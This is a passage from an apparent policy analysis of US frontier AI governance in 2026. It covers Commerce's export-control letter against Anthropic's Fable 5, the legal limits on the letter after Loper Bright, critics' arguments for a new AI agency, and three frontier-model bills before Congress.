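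OpenAI also came under pressure, and at the government's request it began its release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview on June 26. Axios reported that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and wanted the administration to codify the voluntary vetting process that Trump set up by executive order on June 2.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Lutnick's letter was an *is-informed letter*, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But none had covered access to an AI model by every foreigner.

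The letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets Commerce require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

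Mayer Brown's lawyers called this use of the powers novel and raised several difficulties:

- **The item.** The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce hadn't said which item the models were necessary for. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, which a company can send abroad like a file, and not the model as such.
- **The export.** A customer who sends questions to Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
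- **The countries.** The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian.

They added that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. The bill is only modest evidence that the department lacks this power, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The old advisory opinions are a more serious problem, because companies had relied on them for years and Commerce still had them on its website.

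An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the courts may never settle the question in this case.

### How much of the gap do export controls fill?

The episode disproves the 2025 argument as a prediction about what the government could do in practice, because an agency used an existing authority to take a frontier model off the market in one evening. The argument could still be right about what the law allows.

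Even if a court upheld the whole letter, export controls would be an odd substitute for a power to license models. They depend on a foreign person being involved. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users, and a company that checked its customers' passports might have kept serving Americans. Commerce also acted after the model was released. It could make development harder by keeping foreign employees away from a model, but that is not a power to decide whether a company may train one.

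Commerce also had no agreed test to apply to Fable 5. Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments had no common standard for how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before they act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The FAA also lacks an agreed test, but it clearly has the power to refuse a certificate, while Commerce's power to act on Fable 5 was not clearly settled.

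Bullock and colleagues' assessment has held up fairly well. They rated further use of export controls as likely and warned that existing powers could supply only pieces of an oversight regime.

### The "super intelligence" order

Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026 added nothing to these powers. It tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). This instruction appears to need only the president's general authority over the executive branch, and it places no duty on AI companies. The same day, several AI company leaders signed a separate accord with the White House, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry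 accord*).

The order kept the definition of AI already in federal law. It also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the current one. Changing the definition in federal law could alter the reach of any law that relies on it, but the president can't change it by executive order.

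## Why do critics want new legislation, and do the replies succeed?

The critics who want a new AI law argue against relying on old statutes in general, and none of them appears to name the CSET report. The closest to a direct criticism comes from CSET itself, where one of the report's authors wrote about how a Supreme Court ruling could affect the approach. A defender of the report therefore has to assemble some of the replies from what Corrigan and colleagues wrote for other purposes.

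### Regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that a government runs up regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws that suit a new technology. The term is adapted from *technical debt*, programmers' name for shortcuts that help them ship software on time but slow later work. One of their examples is the June 2026 use of export controls against Anthropic's models. The sponsors of a bill to require shutdown switches in AI systems have a similar complaint. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut those models down.

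Ramzanali and Lenhart think Congress has failed for decades to deal properly with problems in the markets that AI developers rely on. Developers train models on data from websites and data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart therefore think a law covering only a few frontier developers would also be incomplete. They want a new expert agency with rules on competition and data protection as well as safety testing.

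The objection is weak against CSET's own case study, because Congress wrote the aviation statutes to keep aircraft safe and the FAA would be using them for that purpose. The FAA's software assurance process does look like technical debt in the programmers' sense, but the agency can fix it without Congress. The objection is much stronger for general-purpose models, because no industry's statute fits them, and CSET conceded that some chatbots may fall outside every agency's powers. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the danger comes from AI in cockpits and loan offices and how much comes from the models themselves.

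Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, also proposes a new body in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license models, and he calls his notes preliminary.

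CSET replies that a new agency would take years to become effective. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Sunstein offers as the latest precedent, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010. But it took over staff and powers from older regulators, and an AI commission would inherit less. CSET's reply also gets weaker with time, since an agency created when CSET made it, in July 2024, could well be at work by now. The delay is a good reason for existing regulators to act in the meantime, but it is also a reason for Congress to start early.

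### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, courts followed a rule called Chevron deference. If a statute was unclear, a judge accepted the responsible agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Judges must now work out the best reading themselves, though the agency's view can still persuade them.

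The major questions doctrine is a separate and stricter rule. An agency making a decision of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorization from Congress, so a plausible reading of the statute isn't enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court relied on the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that it could push electricity generation away from coal. The justices are especially suspicious when an agency claims a sweeping new power under an old law.

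In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied the legal obstacles to requiring companies to get government approval before training or releasing AI models. They concluded that Congress would first have to pass a new statute because of the major questions doctrine and other principles of administrative law.

Corrigan and Daniels see the ruling as a reason to use existing powers. In their FedScoop article, they suggest that regulators who use existing rules may face fewer legal challenges from AI companies. They add in the Council on Foreign Relations article that agencies would not have to spend scarce resources on new regulatory processes that might end up in court.

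Dewey Murdick, who was CSET's executive director, and Daniels, who co-wrote the report, are more cautious in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*. They still advise agencies to use their existing powers, but they expect the ruling to raise questions about how agencies understand those powers. They also want judges to learn more about AI, since judges will now settle more of these questions.

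### A clear grant and a stretched one

The FedScoop argument is about existing *rules*, while the CSET thesis is about existing *powers*. An agency takes little legal risk when it applies an existing regulation to a new product. It takes more when it writes a new regulation under an old statute, and how much more depends on the statute.

If the FAA issued a rule on how much test data a manufacturer must supply for the landing camera's neural network, it would rely on its duty to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their parts. A manufacturer who sued could argue that a network installed in an aircraft isn't part of the aircraft, but that argument would almost certainly fail. It could also argue that safety doesn't require the rule. But Congress gave that judgment to the FAA, and under *Loper Bright*, courts must respect such a grant as long as the agency stays within its limits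 and gives good reasons. The major questions doctrine is unlikely to help the manufacturer either, because the FAA has certified aircraft for decades and the network would be one more component.

Suppose a president ordered Commerce to license every frontier model before release, citing the Defense Production Act. The government's lawyers would have to argue that forbidding a company to release its own model is a way of allocating resources for national defense. Before 2024 they might have asked a court to accept this as a reasonable reading of the law, but now it would have to be the best reading, and it probably isn't. The major questions doctrine makes their position worse, because the order would require a large industry to get government permission for its releases, based on a 1950 law that doesn't mention any such system.

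So the reply works for aviation but not for licensing models, where critics most want a statute. Many powers fall between these cases, and an agency may not know how strong one of them is until somebody sues. Murdick and Daniels' first recommendation may be one of these doubtful cases. They want companies to report AI incidents to regulators or a neutral body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they speak of making this mandatory. But NIST isn't a regulator and has no general power to demand reports from companies.

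A new statute would settle whether an agency has the power to regulate AI, but companies could still sue on other grounds. Mark and Scher expect First Amendment claims. They think the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that a licensing system could survive with the right procedural safeguards. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI, and a new agency would have the same problem as an existing one.

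### What a new administration can undo

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the FAA kept all its statutory powers. But it lost some of the help with talent and testing that Corrigan and colleagues had hoped would make those powers usable.

Consumer lending is a clearer case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. Some lenders use machine-learning models whose decisions are hard to explain. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told them that using a complex model did not excuse them from this requirement, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* recounts. In a second circular in 2023, the CFPB added that lenders couldn't simply pick the closest reason from a sample form. CSET's approach calls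 for this kind of document, in which an agency applies an old law it administers to AI. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

The law itself didn't change, but that only partly answers the critics, because private lawsuits can't fully replace an agency that has lost interest in enforcing it. Lenders still owe applicants specific reasons for a refusal, and an applicant can sue without waiting for the CFPB. But people who are refused a loan rarely know how the lender's model produced that result, while a regulator's examiners can demand to see the model.

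Agencies can better protect their work by writing regulations, because a later administration can repeal them only after public notice and comment, and must defend its reasons in court. But regulations take longer to write, so an agency that wants lasting rules has to give up some of the speed that CSET considers the main advantage of existing powers.

Critics can't claim too much from this either. Congress created the CFPB as a new agency after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with a new set of dangers, and its new leaders still withdrew its guidance. A statute can reduce the problem by setting deadlines, imposing duties directly on companies, or letting injured people sue, but it can't make an unwilling official enforce it.

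### Presidential regulation

Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who use the term *presidential regulation* for the way the Trump administration dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. Meyer and Sitaraman consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute or an ordinary agency regulation. The Fable 5 episode fits the description well, because Commerce acted by private letter and the restrictions ended after informal negotiations.

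This is a fair criticism of how the White House used existing authority, but the CSET report recommends rulemaking, which at the FAA would take place in public and leave a record that a court could review. Existing statutes allow both methods, however, and an administration in a hurry will be tempted to use the private one. The 2018 export control law even exempts Commerce from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Corrigan and colleagues' mapping procedure is used to check whether an agency has a power, and it would be useful to check also what process the agency must follow when it uses that power.

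The practice has continued. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

A new commission might not escape the president's influence. Sunstein would prefer an independent one, probably with five members, to reduce political pressure. But he notes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected almost the whole idea of independent agencies, and he doubts that Congress can still create one. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly promise not to fire members without good cause, but nobody could enforce that promise. New legislation could therefore do more to reduce secrecy than to limit presidential control, because it could require published reasons and court review.

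### Existing law as a reason to wait

Corrigan and colleagues make the CSET argument that agencies should write new rules for AI under old statutes. Others who praise existing law say it is a reason for few new rules or none.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization that favors light regulation, calls its policy "strategic forbearance". Agencies would enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gathered evidence about AI. Waiting has what economists call option value, because regulators can write better rules once they know more, and a bad early rule is hard to remove. The organization also asks agencies to find regulations that assume a human operator, such as the FAA's requirement that pilots hold a medical certificate. This overlaps with CSET's search for outdated procedures, but the organization's aim is to remove obstacles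 to AI rather than to control it.

Its main precedent is a 2004 law in which Congress barred the FAA for years from writing safety rules for private human spaceflight unless a serious incident occurred. The industry grew, but the FAA still licensed every launch to protect the public, and passengers had to receive written warnings and consent to the risk. Frontier models have no equivalent of the launch license, and a person whose hospital goes offline after an AI-assisted cyberattack hasn't consented to the risk. The precedent supports waiting to regulate risks that users knowingly accept, but it is a weak argument for leaving out the license.

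Chisholm trusts courts more than agencies in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, written for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group. He welcomes the end of Chevron deference because he thinks judges learn more from handling real disputes than officials do from trying to anticipate them. One of his examples is a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

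Compensation after the fact works well when a refund can fix the harm, but badly when the harm is irreversible or larger than the developer could pay for. Proposals on frontier models are mainly about such harms. Chisholm leaves room for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, but he says lawmakers who want them should name the danger, show why current law falls short, and fit the remedy to the danger. That is a reasonable test for the bills now in Congress.

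### Three proposals in Congress

In September 2026 a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary agreements with AI companies weren't enough. It asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. By early December lawmakers had put forward three serious proposals on frontier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

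| Proposal | Power that present statutes don't clearly give | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Blocking a model because it is dangerous, after evaluation by independent organizations | Revised version of a July bill; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model | Introduced December 3; not law |
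| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Setting binding safety standards, testing models inside companies, and limiting how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, backed the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which required risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk partly by scale, with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. ARI objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model, and that the bill would override state laws immediately while its system of private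 auditors took years to build. The revised version addresses much of this criticism, but it still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the FAA certifies aircraft. It would create the license for release that the Institute for Law & AI could not find in existing law. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does informally, which means much of its value would come from giving that practice a legal basis.

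The SAFE AI Act would go furthest beyond current powers. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, when there may be no sale or export for an existing regulator to act on. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce body that tests AI models, could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on an agency's willingness to act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties.

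All three name a danger and a missing power, so they mostly meet Chisholm's test. But not every new statute would be an improvement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft the company circulated in Congress could have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Courts may take a narrow new law as evidence that Congress meant to rule out broader uses of existing laws.

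Time is the main problem for all three bills. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, or in September 2028 if the president signed it in March 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a bill would also have to survive a veto from a president whose administration says it prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds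 vote in both chambers. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and it has one Republican backer.
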